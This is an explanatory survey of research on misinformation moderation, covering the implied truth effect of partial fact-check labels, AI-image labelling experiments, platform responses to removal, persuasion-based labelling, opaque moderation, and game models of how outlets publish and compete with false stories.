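Unlike ranking formulas, which act on every post at once, fact-checkers review posts one at a time. Inventing a story is much quicker than checking it, so they reach only some of the false posts. When a platform removes or labels the ones they find, the false posts they missed still look just like true ones. In the inspection game described earlier, a user who knew the odds trusted the remaining posts slightly more than before. Psychologists have tested whether real readers do the same.

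### Experiments with unlabelled headlines

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) starts from a Bayesian model of a single reader. The reader has a prior belief that a headline is true, and estimates how likely it is that fact-checkers have looked at it and how often they make mistakes. In the model, a warning always lowers the reader's belief in the headline, and the absence of a warning always raises it because the headline may have passed a check.

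Their first experiment, in the summer of 2017, had 5,271 American participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines shown as Facebook posts. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating for false headlines was 0.220 in the control group and 0.187 with the tag. In the group that saw warnings, false headlines without the tag averaged 0.229, and true headlines averaged 0.542, compared with 0.530 in the control group.

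These effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. In the second experiment, in 2019, the researchers stamped the word "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines. They asked 1,568 people who share political content online whether they would consider sharing each headline. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
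|---|---|---|---|
| **False, labelled** | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| **False, unlabelled** | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| **True, unlabelled** | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| **True, labelled** | – | – | 46.0% |

The "TRUE" labels removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. The model predicts that the effect will disappear if fact-checkers mark true and false headlines at the same rate, because a missing label then carries no information. It does not predict the reversal. Participants' accounts fit this explanation. With "FALSE" labels only, 38.3 per cent said that unlabelled headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0 per cent when both labels were used.

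Pennycook and colleagues conclude that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, warnings will make people believe and share false news more on average. Their second experiment gives roughly that figure. A label cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points and a missing label raised it by 6.4, so the two effects balance when 32 per cent of false headlines are labelled. The ratings in the first experiment would put the balance at about 21 per cent.

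This calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when labels are rare. The researchers say it may shrink, and Bayes's rule implies that it should. Suppose a reader gives a false headline a 30 per cent chance of being true, and knows that fact-checkers tag a tenth of false headlines and no true ones. The reader's belief falls to zero for a tagged headline and rises to 32.3 per cent for an untagged one. Averaged over all the false headlines, it falls to 29.0 per cent. If the reader knows the tagging rate, tagging lowers this average however low the rate is.

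Partial labelling can therefore do net harm in two ways: readers may overestimate how much the fact-checkers cover, or someone other than the reader may react to the labelling. The experiments don't settle whether readers overestimate coverage. The researchers told participants in the second study that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75 per cent of the headlines, so most of the unlabelled ones had passed a check. On a platform where checks are rare, readers who assumed this about unlabelled headlines would usually be wrong, and we don't know how far they would adjust.

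### Labels on AI-generated images

The effect of partial labelling now matters for regulation because China has required labels on AI-generated media since September 2025 and the EU's AI Act also requires them, but platforms are unlikely to label everything. In two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true.

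Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, give more detail on the size of the effect. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had happened. Labels on three of the six AI images lowered their perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of label, "AI-generated" or "Misleading", made no measurable difference. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

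The increase was statistically significant for genuine photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). The study was too small to tell whether the increase was confined to genuine photographs. If so, labelling had a benefit, because people became more confident in pictures of real events.

An AI label indicates how an image was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026) found that when some images carried AI labels, people gave more credence to false claims illustrated with human-made images. This harmful side effect is closer to the original implied truth effect than Pawelczyk's result is.

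Other recent work suggests that labels sometimes do little even for the content they mark. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding in its title from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. More trust in unlabelled pictures would be an improvement for these readers.

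The evidence for some spillover onto unlabelled content is fairly good, though the size of the spillover varies and it isn't always harmful. But in all of these experiments, the researchers chose which posts people saw. On a real platform, software selects the posts, and its selection can change in response to the extra trust in unlabelled content.

### When the platform reacts

Acemoglu and colleagues work through this response in their Example 1, which adds moderation to the example from the previous section. In that example, a right-wing article comes from a source that is truthful one time in three, and users form two equal camps with prior beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4. Before anyone sees the article, a regulator removes each piece of misinformation with probability δ and never removes a truthful article. Users know δ.

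Out of 300 such articles, 100 are truthful and 200 are misinformation, and 200(1 − δ) of the misinformation articles survive. The truthful share of the remaining articles is 100/(100 + 200(1 − δ)), or 1/(3 − 2δ). A user with prior belief *b* who also takes the article's message into account, as before, believes a surviving article is truthful with probability *b*/(*b* + 1 − δ).

The table shows how the example changes as δ rises. "Exposure" is the average number of users who see a piece of misinformation, counting removed pieces as zero.

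| Share removed (δ) | Surviving articles that are truthful | Left-wing users' belief | Right-wing users' belief | Audience the platform chooses | Exposure | Exposure if the audience stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 43% | right-wing half | 0.50*N* | 0.50*N* |
| 0.2 | 38% | 24% | 48% | right-wing half | 0.40*N* | 0.40*N* |
| 0.25 | 40% | 25% | 50% | everyone | 0.75*N* | 0.375*N* |
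| 0.4 | 45% | 29% | 56% | everyone | 0.60*N* | 0.30*N* |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 60% | everyone | 0.50*N* | 0.25*N* |
| 0.75 | 67% | 50% | 75% | everyone | 0.25*N* | 0.125*N* |

Below δ = 1/4, left-wing users would still criticise the article, so the platform keeps it inside the right-wing bubble and removal reduces exposure to misinformation. At δ = 1/4, their belief also reaches 1/4. As before, they become willing to share at this level, and the platform does best by connecting everyone. Each surviving piece of misinformation then reaches twice as many people, and exposure jumps above its level with no moderation. It stays above that level until the regulator removes half of the misinformation.

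These thresholds depend on a correction to the printed example. Acemoglu and colleagues set *c̃*, the cost of disliking an article, at 2/3, which breaks a condition they impose earlier to rule out equilibria in which everyone always shares everything. With these payoffs, the condition requires κ, the reward per reshare, to be no more than (2*c̃* − 1)/*N*. If *c̃* is 2/3, the limit is 1/(3*N*), and the example's κ of 1/(2*N*) exceeds it. The first threshold would also move to 0.35, because left-wing users would go on criticising for longer. The figures here and in the previous section use a cost of 3/4 because it just satisfies the condition and restores the printed threshold of 1/4. The text of the example also describes the article as equally likely to be truthful or misinformation, although its numbers require one chance in three.

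The last column of the table shows what someone would expect after measuring only the users' reactions. Right-wing users trust surviving articles more, but they were all sharing them already. The implied truth effect therefore does no harm while the audience stays the same, and all the harm comes from the platform's response.

Misjudging how much misinformation is removed also looks more dangerous in this example than it did for a single reader. Suppose the regulator removes a tenth of the misinformation but users believe it removes a quarter. Left-wing users become willing to share, the platform opens the network, and exposure rises from 0.5*N* to 0.9*N*. A platform that earns money from sharing would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its moderation.

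The range of δ over which partial removal does harm depends on how harm is measured. Counting views of misinformation leaves out truthful articles, whose audience also doubles when the network opens. Another measure is how often the information users receive points to the correct answer. In the example, people who don't see the article read something else, which points to the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Without moderation, the figure for all the information users receive is 73.3 per cent. It falls to 71.7 per cent at δ = 0.25 but reaches 74.7 per cent at δ = 0.4, so on this measure the harm ends once the regulator removes a third of the false content.

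The jump is sudden partly because the population is split into two uniform camps, so half of it becomes available at a single point. If opinions were more widely spread, the platform would presumably let people in more gradually.

### Removal and provenance

Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by how close users' beliefs end up to the truth. Their Proposition 2 gives the general result for how much misinformation a regulator should remove if it can detect at most a share δ. For articles above a certain level of reliability, the regulator should remove all it can. For less reliable articles, it should also do so if δ is below a level δ₁ or above a much higher level δ₃. But if δ is between δ₁ and an intermediate level δ₂, the regulator does better to remove less than it can.

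In Example 1, removing just under 1/4 of the misinformation leaves exposure at about 0.375*N*. With the network open, the regulator would have to remove more than 5/8 of it to get exposure below that level. More removal is guaranteed to help only for articles that were fairly reliable to begin with.

Proposition 3 covers a rule that requires platforms to reveal an article's provenance, for example by linking to the medical study it describes or to the full speech behind a quotation. Each user who receives a piece of misinformation then recognises it with probability ρ, independently of other users. Again, weak and strong rules help, but intermediate ones can do harm. However, a highly effective provenance rule works better than removal of equal accuracy, because many users have a chance to catch the misinformation. If each user catches 70 per cent of it, only 9 per cent gets past two users.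 Users also become more careful when they know that others can check.

Weaker provenance rules can backfire even where equally accurate removal would help. In Example 2, where δ and ρ are both 3/16, removal cuts exposure to about 0.41*N*. Under the provenance rule, the platform passes the article from one user to a second and only then to everyone else. The later users know that two people have already let it through, so they all share it unless they spot a problem themselves. About 0.54*N* users share each piece of misinformation, compared with 0.5*N* with no rule.

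The printed example also needs a small correction here. In a large network, the first user would lose about 0.04 by sharing with only one other person, so the platform would have to give that user a somewhat larger friendly audience.

### Labels designed to steer sharing

In the models so far, the regulator marks or removes whatever false content it can find. A platform that knows more than it reveals can also choose what its labels will tell people. Economists study this choice as Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender commits to a rule for sending signals, and a receiver who knows the rule sees a signal, updates by Bayes's rule and acts. The beliefs that the signals produce, weighted by how often each signal is sent, must average to the prior, which limits how the sender can shift beliefs. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation*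 (Hossain, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this condition Bayes plausibility. It explains why a partial warning system produces an implied truth effect among users who understand it, because if a warning lowers belief, the lack of one has to raise it.

Suppose a user gains 1 by sharing a truthful article and loses 1 by sharing a false one, and doesn't care how others react. Of 300 articles, 100 are truthful. With no labels, the user shares nothing. If the platform labels all 200 false articles, the user shares the 100 truthful ones. If it labels only 100 of the false articles, half of the unlabelled articles are truthful, which is just enough to make sharing worthwhile, so the user shares all 200 unlabelled articles. A platform that wanted as many shares as possible would therefore choose partial labelling even if it could identify every false article.

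Candogan and Drakopoulos (2020) study this kind of problem on a network. In their model, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, the platform privately knows how accurate content is and decides how best to signal to rational users whether to engage with it. Yang, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Designing Policies for Truth*, note that the platform's aim can be either to maximise engagement or to minimise misinformation. Because signalling can serve either aim, the existence of a labelling system is weak evidence of which one a platform is pursuing.

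Hossain and colleagues apply persuasion to users who may not care about truth. In their model, the platform predicts how popular a draft post will be and whether it contains misinformation, then advises the user whether to share it. Because the user has two possible actions, two signals are enough for the platform to achieve its best possible result.

Suppose a user has 100 drafts, 50 false and 50 true, and 30 of each would be popular. The user gains 1 from sharing a popular post and loses 1 from sharing an unpopular one, so sharing everything earns 60 − 40 = 20. The platform advises against sharing any of the false drafts and 10 of the unpopular true ones. Those 60 drafts include 30 that would be popular and 30 that would not, so the user gains nothing by ignoring the advice. Sharing the other 40 still earns the user 20, and none of them is false, but nobody sees the 10 true posts that were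 held back.

Hossain and colleagues prove that such advice never lowers the user's expected payoff, and in their simulations it reduces misinformation. They also account for prediction errors, which limit how far the platform can move beliefs, and for how advice changes what a user posts later. But the platform needs to know what each user wants, and users have to trust the advice.

The best labels may differ if creators respond to them. Yang and colleagues add a creator who puts effort into accuracy and cares about the share of positive comments. Readers want their comments to match the truth, and the platform wants misleading posts to get fewer positive ones. In this model, the best policy is to reveal the accuracy of every post, because a creator gains most from being accurate when they expect accurate labels. This is a reason to avoid deliberately vague labels, but it doesn't help a platform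 that lacks the staff to check everything. The "TRUE" labels in Pennycook's experiment are a partial substitute that takes less work, since they need equal rates of checking rather than complete coverage.

### Moderation that users cannot see into

The results of these models depend on the assumption that users know the moderation rule. *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, drops that assumption. Platforms have practical reasons to keep their rules partly hidden, including the risk that bad actors would exploit them. But when rules are hidden, users can suspect the moderator of acting for any reason.

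In Kominers and Shapiro's model, the sender's message has two parts. One is a claim about the world, such as that a public official is corrupt. The other is a "key", a detail someone would need to act on the claim, such as the official's home address. The moderator can block either part. They call a policy benevolent if it leaves the receiver no worse off than without moderation, whatever the truth is and whatever the receiver believes about the moderator.

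If users know the moderation rule and trust it, blocking false claims is benevolent. If the rule is opaque, the result depends on whether users need the blocked information to act, as in the earlier contrast between bomb instructions and vaccine claims. Blocking a key detail, such as an address, can be benevolent when users can do nothing important without it, because they still lack the detail even if they take the blocking as proof of corruption. When users can act on the claim alone, no policy that ever blocks anything is benevolent, even if the moderator knows the truth.

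Their example of the second case is a false claim that genetically modified food is dangerous. Suppose a user gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and suspects that the moderator blocks such claims 60 per cent of the time when they are true and 20 per cent when they are false. Seeing the claim blocked raises the user's estimate to 25 per cent. Distrust of the moderator therefore increases belief in the removed content, unlike the implied truth effect, which increases trust in the content left up.

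This is a worst-case result, as in their work on robust moderation, and the labelling experiments suggest that suspicion this strong is not typical. In Pennycook's second study, "FALSE" labels reduced people's willingness to share false headlines that suited their own politics from 33.7 to 16.7 per cent. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, review the wider literature and conclude that warnings generally work across party lines. But those labels were on visible posts, and a user who sees that a platform has deleted something has less information and may be more suspicious.

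### Looking for the harmful range

To find out whether a platform is in the harmful middle range, a researcher would need to know what share of the misinformation on a topic it removes, how many people see what remains, and how politically mixed that audience is. If the model is right, exposure should fall as removal increases from a low level, rise when the audience becomes mixed, and then fall again. Nobody appears to have published data that would show this pattern.

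Even the first quantity is hard to obtain. Kominers and Shapiro cite Meta's report that it acted on 13.6 million pieces of terrorism-related content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2023, but that count does not show what share of such content was removed. To estimate the share for misinformation, independent checkers would have to judge a random sample of posts before the moderators acted, then record which ones disappeared and when. According to a leaked 2017 Facebook email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, the "disputed" tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers had disputed a story. In Example 1, by contrast, the regulator acts before anyone sees the article.

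The measure that Facebook has favoured, "prevalence", could also hide a rise in views of misinformation. Acemoglu and colleagues quote Facebook's definition, which is how often people see violating content relative to everything they see. For the articles in Example 1, prevalence falls from 67 to 55 per cent when the regulator removes 40 per cent of the misinformation, although the number of times people see misinformation rises by a fifth. To detect that rise, researchers would need the total number of views as well as the percentage.

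The best test of the model would be a platform that expanded fact-checking one country or language at a time, since its ranking software could adapt to each change. Researchers could compare the audiences of unreliable articles that were not removed or labelled before and after each expansion, using countries or languages not yet covered as the control group. They would also have to separate the platform's response from that of users, who might share trusted-looking articles with a wider circle even if the ranking stayed the same. People with chronological feeds could provide a rough check, because if the audience became more mixed among them too, the ranking algorithm would probably not be the whole explanation.

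## How misinformation outlets choose what to publish

Removal and labelling act on false stories that are already published. Outlets seem to publish them simply because readers like them. The best-known evidence is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. It found that the top 1 per cent of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018) reports that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one.

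*The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) uses a game model to show that an outlet trying to spread misinformation can time its output so that false stories get more engagement than true ones, even if every reader would rather have the truth. Higher engagement with false news therefore doesn't prove that people prefer it, whether for its novelty or for some other reason.

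### The publishing game

An outlet publishes a series of true or false stories, and a reader engages with or ignores each one. Readers who value accuracy gain from engaging with a true story and lose from engaging with a false one. A misinformation outlet gains only when a reader engages with a false story, and a mainstream outlet gains only when a reader engages with a true one.

Before choosing a story, the outlet looks at how the last one did. In the simplest version of the model, the next story is true with probability

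- α + γ*E* if the last story was true, and
- β + θ*E* if the last story was false,

where *E* is the share of targeted readers who engaged with the last story. The numbers α and β set a baseline level of accuracy, while γ and θ describe the outlet's reaction to engagement. If γ and θ are both zero, the outlet takes no notice of its readers.

Readers have limited attention. With probability *a*₀, a reader can tell whether the current story is true, and engages only if it is. A reader who can't tell relies on past experience with probability *a*₁, deciding based on whether the outlet's last story was true and whether the reader engaged with it. Otherwise the reader engages with a fixed probability, *p*₀.

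Over a long run of stories, the share that are false is

*F* = (1 − α − γ*x* − θ*y*) / (1 − α + β),

where *x* is the share of all stories that are true and get engagement, and *y* is the share that are false and get engagement. This is really just bookkeeping, because the long-run share of true stories has to equal the average probability that the next story is true. But it gives the outlet a surprising amount of power. Readers decide how much to engage, and the outlet's rule determines how much misinformation comes with each level of engagement, whatever the readers want and however they make up their minds. Game theorists had already studied rules of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game about cooperation.

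If an outlet publishes a true story with probability 0.9 minus 0.8 times its last engagement rate, then α and β are both 0.9 and γ and θ are both −0.8. The formula becomes *F* = 0.1 + 0.8(*x* + *y*), where *x* + *y* is the overall engagement rate. The share of the outlet's stories that are false is therefore 30 per cent when engagement is 25 per cent, and rises to 70 per cent when engagement is 75 per cent.

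### How false stories come to look popular

Suppose this outlet has a reader who can't tell true stories from false ones, and who gains 2 from engaging with a true story and loses 1 from engaging with a false one, the values Stewart and colleagues use in many of their simulations. At 25 per cent engagement, each story the reader engages with is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 on average, so the reader has good reason to engage more. The average falls to 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 at 75 per cent engagement, which gives the reader reason to cut back. A reader who kept careful track of these payoffs would settle at an engagement rate of about 35 per cent, where 38 per cent of the stories are false.

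A less careful reader's engagement is sometimes above and sometimes below that rate. The table shows a reader who engages at a rate of 25 per cent for 200 stories and 75 per cent for another 200.

| | True stories published | True stories engaged with | False stories published | False stories engaged with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-engagement spell** | 140 | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| **High-engagement spell** | 60 | 45 | 140 | 105 |
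| **Total** | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |

Within each spell, the reader treats true and false stories alike. Overall, false stories still get 50% more engagement, because the outlet publishes most of them when the reader is engaging with nearly everything. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the reader prefers false stories.

The effect depends on the outlet's reaction. If it published equal numbers of true and false stories throughout, both kinds would get 50 per cent engagement. In the supplement to an earlier preprint, Stewart and colleagues prove more generally that, without feedback, inattentive readers engage equally with both kinds, and readers who can spot some of the falsehoods engage more with true stories.

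To find out which rules work best, the researchers drew 100 million rules at random and simulated how an inattentive, truth-seeking reader would respond to each. They counted a misinformation outlet as successful if more than half its stories were false and its engagement per false story was in the top tenth. The simulated readers of these outlets engaged with 65 per cent of false stories and 33 per cent of true ones. About 72 per cent of the successful outlets used an aggressive type of rule, under which the share of stories that are false is always at least as large as the share that readers engage with. Under one such rule, the outlet keeps publishing false stories for as long as the reader engages with them. When the reader ignores one, there is a 10 per cent chance that the next story will be true. After a true story, the outlet publishes only true stories until the reader engages with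 one, and then there is a 90 per cent chance that the next story will be false.

### How inattentive readers have to be

The results of these simulations depend heavily on readers' inattention. Readers try out new habits and compare the payoffs, and a parameter σ measures how closely they attend to the difference. The probability of switching from habit *i* to habit *j* is 1/(1 + exp[σ(*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*)]), where *w* is the average payoff per published story. In the example, raising engagement from 25 to 75 per cent would lower the payoff from 0.275 to −0.075. At σ = 1, the value in the main simulations, a reader who tried this would keep the worse habit 41 per cent of the time. At σ = 100, the reader would almost never keep it. Simulated readers also change their habits in small steps, so most of their switching probabilities are even closer to 50 per cent. Stewart and colleagues call such readers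 "somewhat inattentive", which seems to understate their inattention.

Even perfectly rational readers would see a lot of misinformation. With the payoffs above, readers benefit from engaging with everything an outlet publishes as long as more than a third of it is true. The outlet can therefore publish almost two false stories for every true one, provided readers would leave permanently if it published a higher share of falsehoods. This helps explain why misinformation sites carry so much plausible material. But readers who engage with everything don't appear to prefer falsehoods, so inattention is still needed to explain why false stories get more engagement.

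The mechanism also requires targeting. In the example, the outlet responds to one reader. If it publishes the same stories to many readers whose habits drift independently, the changes cancel out and its engagement rate hardly changes. In the preprint's simulations, the gap shrinks as targeting weakens and eventually disappears. The mechanism therefore fits a site whose readers' habits change together, or a platform that picks different stories for different people, better than a site that shows everyone the same page.

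An outlet that doesn't want to mislead anyone can fall into the same pattern. Suppose its editors care only about engagement but believe readers like false stories, so they publish more of them whenever engagement rises. False stories then get more engagement, which seems to confirm the belief, even though the outlet might have done better with true stories.

### Six possible situations

Stewart and colleagues next let both outlets and readers adjust, and varied what readers want and how closely they attend to their payoffs. The analysis produced three regions for each type of outlet, labeled F1 to F3 for misinformation outlets and T1 to T3 for mainstream ones. The last column of the table shows which of their tests, described below, provides evidence against each region.

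| Region | Outlet promotes | Readers prefer | Attention | More engagement goes to | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F1** | false stories | true stories | high | true stories | headline data |
| **F2** | false stories | true stories | low | false stories | – |
| **F3** | false stories | false stories | any | false stories | surveys |
| **T1** | true stories | false stories | high | false stories | headline data |
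| **T2** | true stories | false stories | low | true stories | surveys |
| **T3** | true stories | true stories | any | true stories | – |

In regions F2 and T2, engagement patterns match what the outlet wants and are the opposite of what readers want. The usual interpretation of engagement data overlooks these two regions. Anyone who sees false stories doing well on a misinformation site will assume the site is in F3, but the same pattern would appear in F2.

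### A thousand headlines and two surveys

The first test used the 25 most recent stories from each of 40 sites, 20 mainstream and 20 known for misinformation. In November 2020, each of 1,000 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 20 of the stories' headlines. The researchers then compared the ratings with the number of likes, comments and shares each story had received on Facebook.

Within mainstream sites, stories that looked more accurate got more engagement (average correlation 0.13), while within misinformation sites they got less (−0.11). These results rule out F1, in which attentive readers of misinformation sites would have favoured the accurate stories, and T1, in which attentive readers of mainstream sites would have favoured the inaccurate ones.

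To choose between the remaining regions, the researchers needed evidence about what readers want. They surveyed 511 Americans, 124 of whom regularly used at least one misinformation site, and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to such sites. Participants saw a mixture of true and false headlines, rated their accuracy, and said whether they would click on or share each one. Every group preferred headlines they thought were accurate. Among the Twitter users, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived accuracy went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in willingness to click and 0.64 in willingness to share. The results were similar when the researchers used fact-checkers' verdicts instead of participants' ratings.

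If readers of misinformation sites prefer accurate news, F3 is ruled out, leaving F2. If readers of mainstream sites also prefer it, T2 is ruled out, leaving T3. Stewart and colleagues conclude that misinformation sites induce their readers to engage with falsehoods, while mainstream sites want what their readers want.

This also suggests a new reading of the Twitter study, which covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated. Stewart and colleagues think those stories came largely from misinformation sources, where their model predicts that falsehoods will do better. Studies with a more balanced mix of sources have found that true stories get as much engagement or more. The explanation is plausible, and someone could easily test it by sorting the Twitter stories by original source and checking whether the advantage of falsehood disappears or reverses among those from mainstream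 outlets.

### Doubts about the evidence

The correlations are small, and squaring them suggests that perceived accuracy accounts for 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in engagement within a typical site. The confidence interval for misinformation sites runs from −0.22 to −0.01, and it just includes zero when the data are not standardised. The headlines also date from the weeks after the 2020 US election, when Facebook's emergency changes to its feed were in force.

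Stewart and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the correlation to identify outlets that set out to spread misinformation. An analyst would need about 650 stories from a single site to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.11 there, and the study collected only 25 per site. Even then, a negative correlation could come from an outlet whose editors had merely misjudged their readers.

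The surveys measure what people say they would do, and people may want to seem more discerning than they are. Asking for an accuracy rating first may also have made participants think about accuracy. Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with 516 people without that question. Users of misinformation sites still preferred headlines that other people had rated as accurate, but the coefficients fell to about 0.05. The researchers attribute the drop to the cruder measure of accuracy, an average of other people's ratings. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from removing the question.

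A more awkward problem is that the survey excluded inattentive readers, the people the theory is about. The researchers dropped 87 of the 206 Twitter users who began it for failing an attention check, which is a normal precaution. The survey shows what people who share misinformation prefer when they are paying attention. Those preferences are consistent with F2, but the survey doesn't show how people choose while scrolling.

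The argument by elimination also works only if the six regions cover all the possibilities, and they leave one out. The accurate stories on a misinformation site may often be routine news that readers have already seen elsewhere, while its false stories are exclusive. Readers who wanted the truth but couldn't always recognise it might then engage more with the false stories, even if the outlet never reacted to engagement. On a mainstream site, the exclusive stories are more likely to be accurate, so the correlation could be positive there for the same reason.

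### Catching an outlet in the act

The evidence for F2 is therefore indirect, because these tests did not observe any outlet changing what it published. The headline data cover each site at only one point in time. To test the mechanism, researchers would need a long, dated sequence of stories from each outlet, with an accuracy rating and an early engagement figure for each story. They could then estimate α, β, γ and θ by checking whether engagement with one story predicts the accuracy of the next. γ and θ should be negative for misinformation outlets and positive for mainstream ones. Researchers could also check whether true and false stories published within a few days of each other get nearly equal engagement. The worked example suggests they should, because the engagement gap comes from comparing different spells.

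A correlation over time could still mislead, since a dramatic event such as a disputed election raises engagement and produces rumours at the same time. A better test would use changes in engagement unrelated to the news, such as those caused by a feed change that a platform introduces for some outlets before others. If this cut a misinformation outlet's engagement rate from 75 to 25 per cent, the rule in the example would reduce its false stories from 70 to 30 per cent of output. The outlet would be publishing the truth to win its readers back, and would publish more false stories again once they returned. A platform that judged it on one month's output could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had reformed.

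### Competition between news sources

Stewart and colleagues mostly study one outlet at a time. In the preprint, they found that readers engage with more of a misinformation site's false stories when it is one of many sources, because the site matters less to their overall payoff. But the other sources in that model don't respond to the site. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how competing sources respond to each other, using a model first circulated in 2024. These sources compete for political influence, unlike the creators in the earlier clickbait model, who compete for places in a ranked feed.

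The simulation has 500 people and ten news sources. Two players, left and right, control five sources each and try to pull opinion their way. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, every source publishes either factual news or misinformation. Misinformation reaches people whose opinions are further from the source's own, but it damages the source's credibility. Credibility is a running average of the source's past honesty, and sceptical people give it more weight than susceptible people do.

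With the paper's standard settings, publishing misinformation never reduces a source's immediate influence on anyone. A fully credible source gains no influence over a completely sceptical person, but its influence on a completely susceptible person whose opinion is 0.2 away rises from 0.14 to 0.37. The harm to the source comes later, when it loses credibility. A source with no credibility left gains influence even over the sceptic, from 0.02 to 0.05. Such a source seems trapped, since it has little to lose in the short run by lying again.

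Amini and colleagues use quantal response equilibrium, in which the two players choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones, and each player's probabilities depend on the other's. In the usual version, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(τ × expected payoff), where τ measures rationality. If one of two options has an expected payoff 0.2 higher, a player with τ = 1 picks it 55 per cent of the time, and a player with τ = 10 picks it 88 per cent of the time. At τ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as τ grows the result approaches an ordinary equilibrium, in which both players always choose a best response.

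In the inspection game at the start, a harsher penalty reduced reviewing but left the rate of lying at 20 per cent. But in the quantal response equilibrium with τ = 1, the same penalty cuts lying from 19 to 8 per cent and reviewing from 49 to 35 per cent. Both fall, as they did in Rauhut and Junker's theft experiment, because players make fewer mistakes when mistakes lower their payoffs more.

In Amini and colleagues' model of competing news sources, each side does best by spreading misinformation through its most partisan outlets and keeping its centrist ones credible. The partisan outlets hold on to susceptible people, while the centrist ones can influence the other camp. If one side publishes more misinformation than in equilibrium, the other's best response is to publish more too, which makes the two sides' misinformation strategic complements. Amini and colleagues compare this to an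 arms race.

An arms race between rival outlets would bias the results of a simple field study. Suppose a new penalty cuts one side's false stories by 10 percentage points, and its rivals, who face no penalty, respond by cutting theirs by 4. A difference-in-differences study that used the rivals as its control group would report an effect of 6 points, when the true effect was 10 points on one side and 4 on the other.

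Amini and colleagues checked the model by comparing its equilibrium with ratings of 223 real sources by Ad Fontes Media, a company that assesses news outlets. In both, credibility is highest in the centre and falls towards the extremes, but the match is rough. When players control every source freely, credibility in the model goes to nearly 0 or nearly 1, whereas the real ratings change smoothly. The curve looks more realistic when players have to choose from nine ready-made patterns, but Amini and colleagues selected those patterns themselves and already knew the shape of the real data. The same shape would also be expected if extreme outlets simply attracted less careful journalists.

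The assumptions matter at least as much. Players in the model mainly want committed partisans, and someone halfway to the extreme counts for only 18 per cent as much as someone at the extreme. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study analyses how competition between media outlets can lead them to spread misinformation* (2025), the journalism professor Rubén Rivas de Roca praises the model but notes that it takes partisan influence on the media for granted. The model also assumes that like-minded outlets have the most influence. *A theory of media bias and disinformation* (Foerster, 2023) lets readers choose their outlet and check its claims, and finds that competition typically leads moderately biased readers to follow an outlet slanted against their own side.

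Some of the policy results are also fragile. If credibility matters enough to readers, the equilibrium reverses, so partisan outlets become honest and centrist outlets spread misinformation. Amini and colleagues found the same reversal in the 2024 version, where readers judged stories only by their source. The published paper also finds that making a highly susceptible public more sceptical can lead outlets to publish more misinformation, as they compete for the people who are still easy to persuade. The paper is inconsistent about whether people then see more misinformation, since exposure falls according to the text but rises according to a figure caption.

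The two models differ on why outlets benefit from publishing falsehoods. Amini and colleagues assume that misinformation attracts extra attention, and cite the Twitter study in support. Stewart and colleagues argue that the Twitter study can't establish this, and the outlets in their model publish misinformation without that assumption. If false stories have no special appeal, outlets lose their main reason for the arms race.

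The models also seem to make conflicting predictions about what happens when an outlet loses its audience. In the publishing game, a misinformation outlet publishes more true stories when engagement falls. In the competition model, the side that starts with fewer supporters publishes more misinformation. However, the publishing game describes a short-term drop in engagement, while the competition model describes a lasting political disadvantage. A platform could look for both effects by demoting partisan outlets at staggered dates and recording what they publish in the first few weeks and again a year later. Experimenters have also had senders compete in the laboratory, where they can control audience size directly.

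## Warnings, fact-checks and extra clicks before sharing

Outlets publish false stories, but ordinary users do much of the spreading, so platforms have tried interrupting people just before they share something. In October 2020, for instance, Twitter began showing users a window that invited them to add a comment before reposting.

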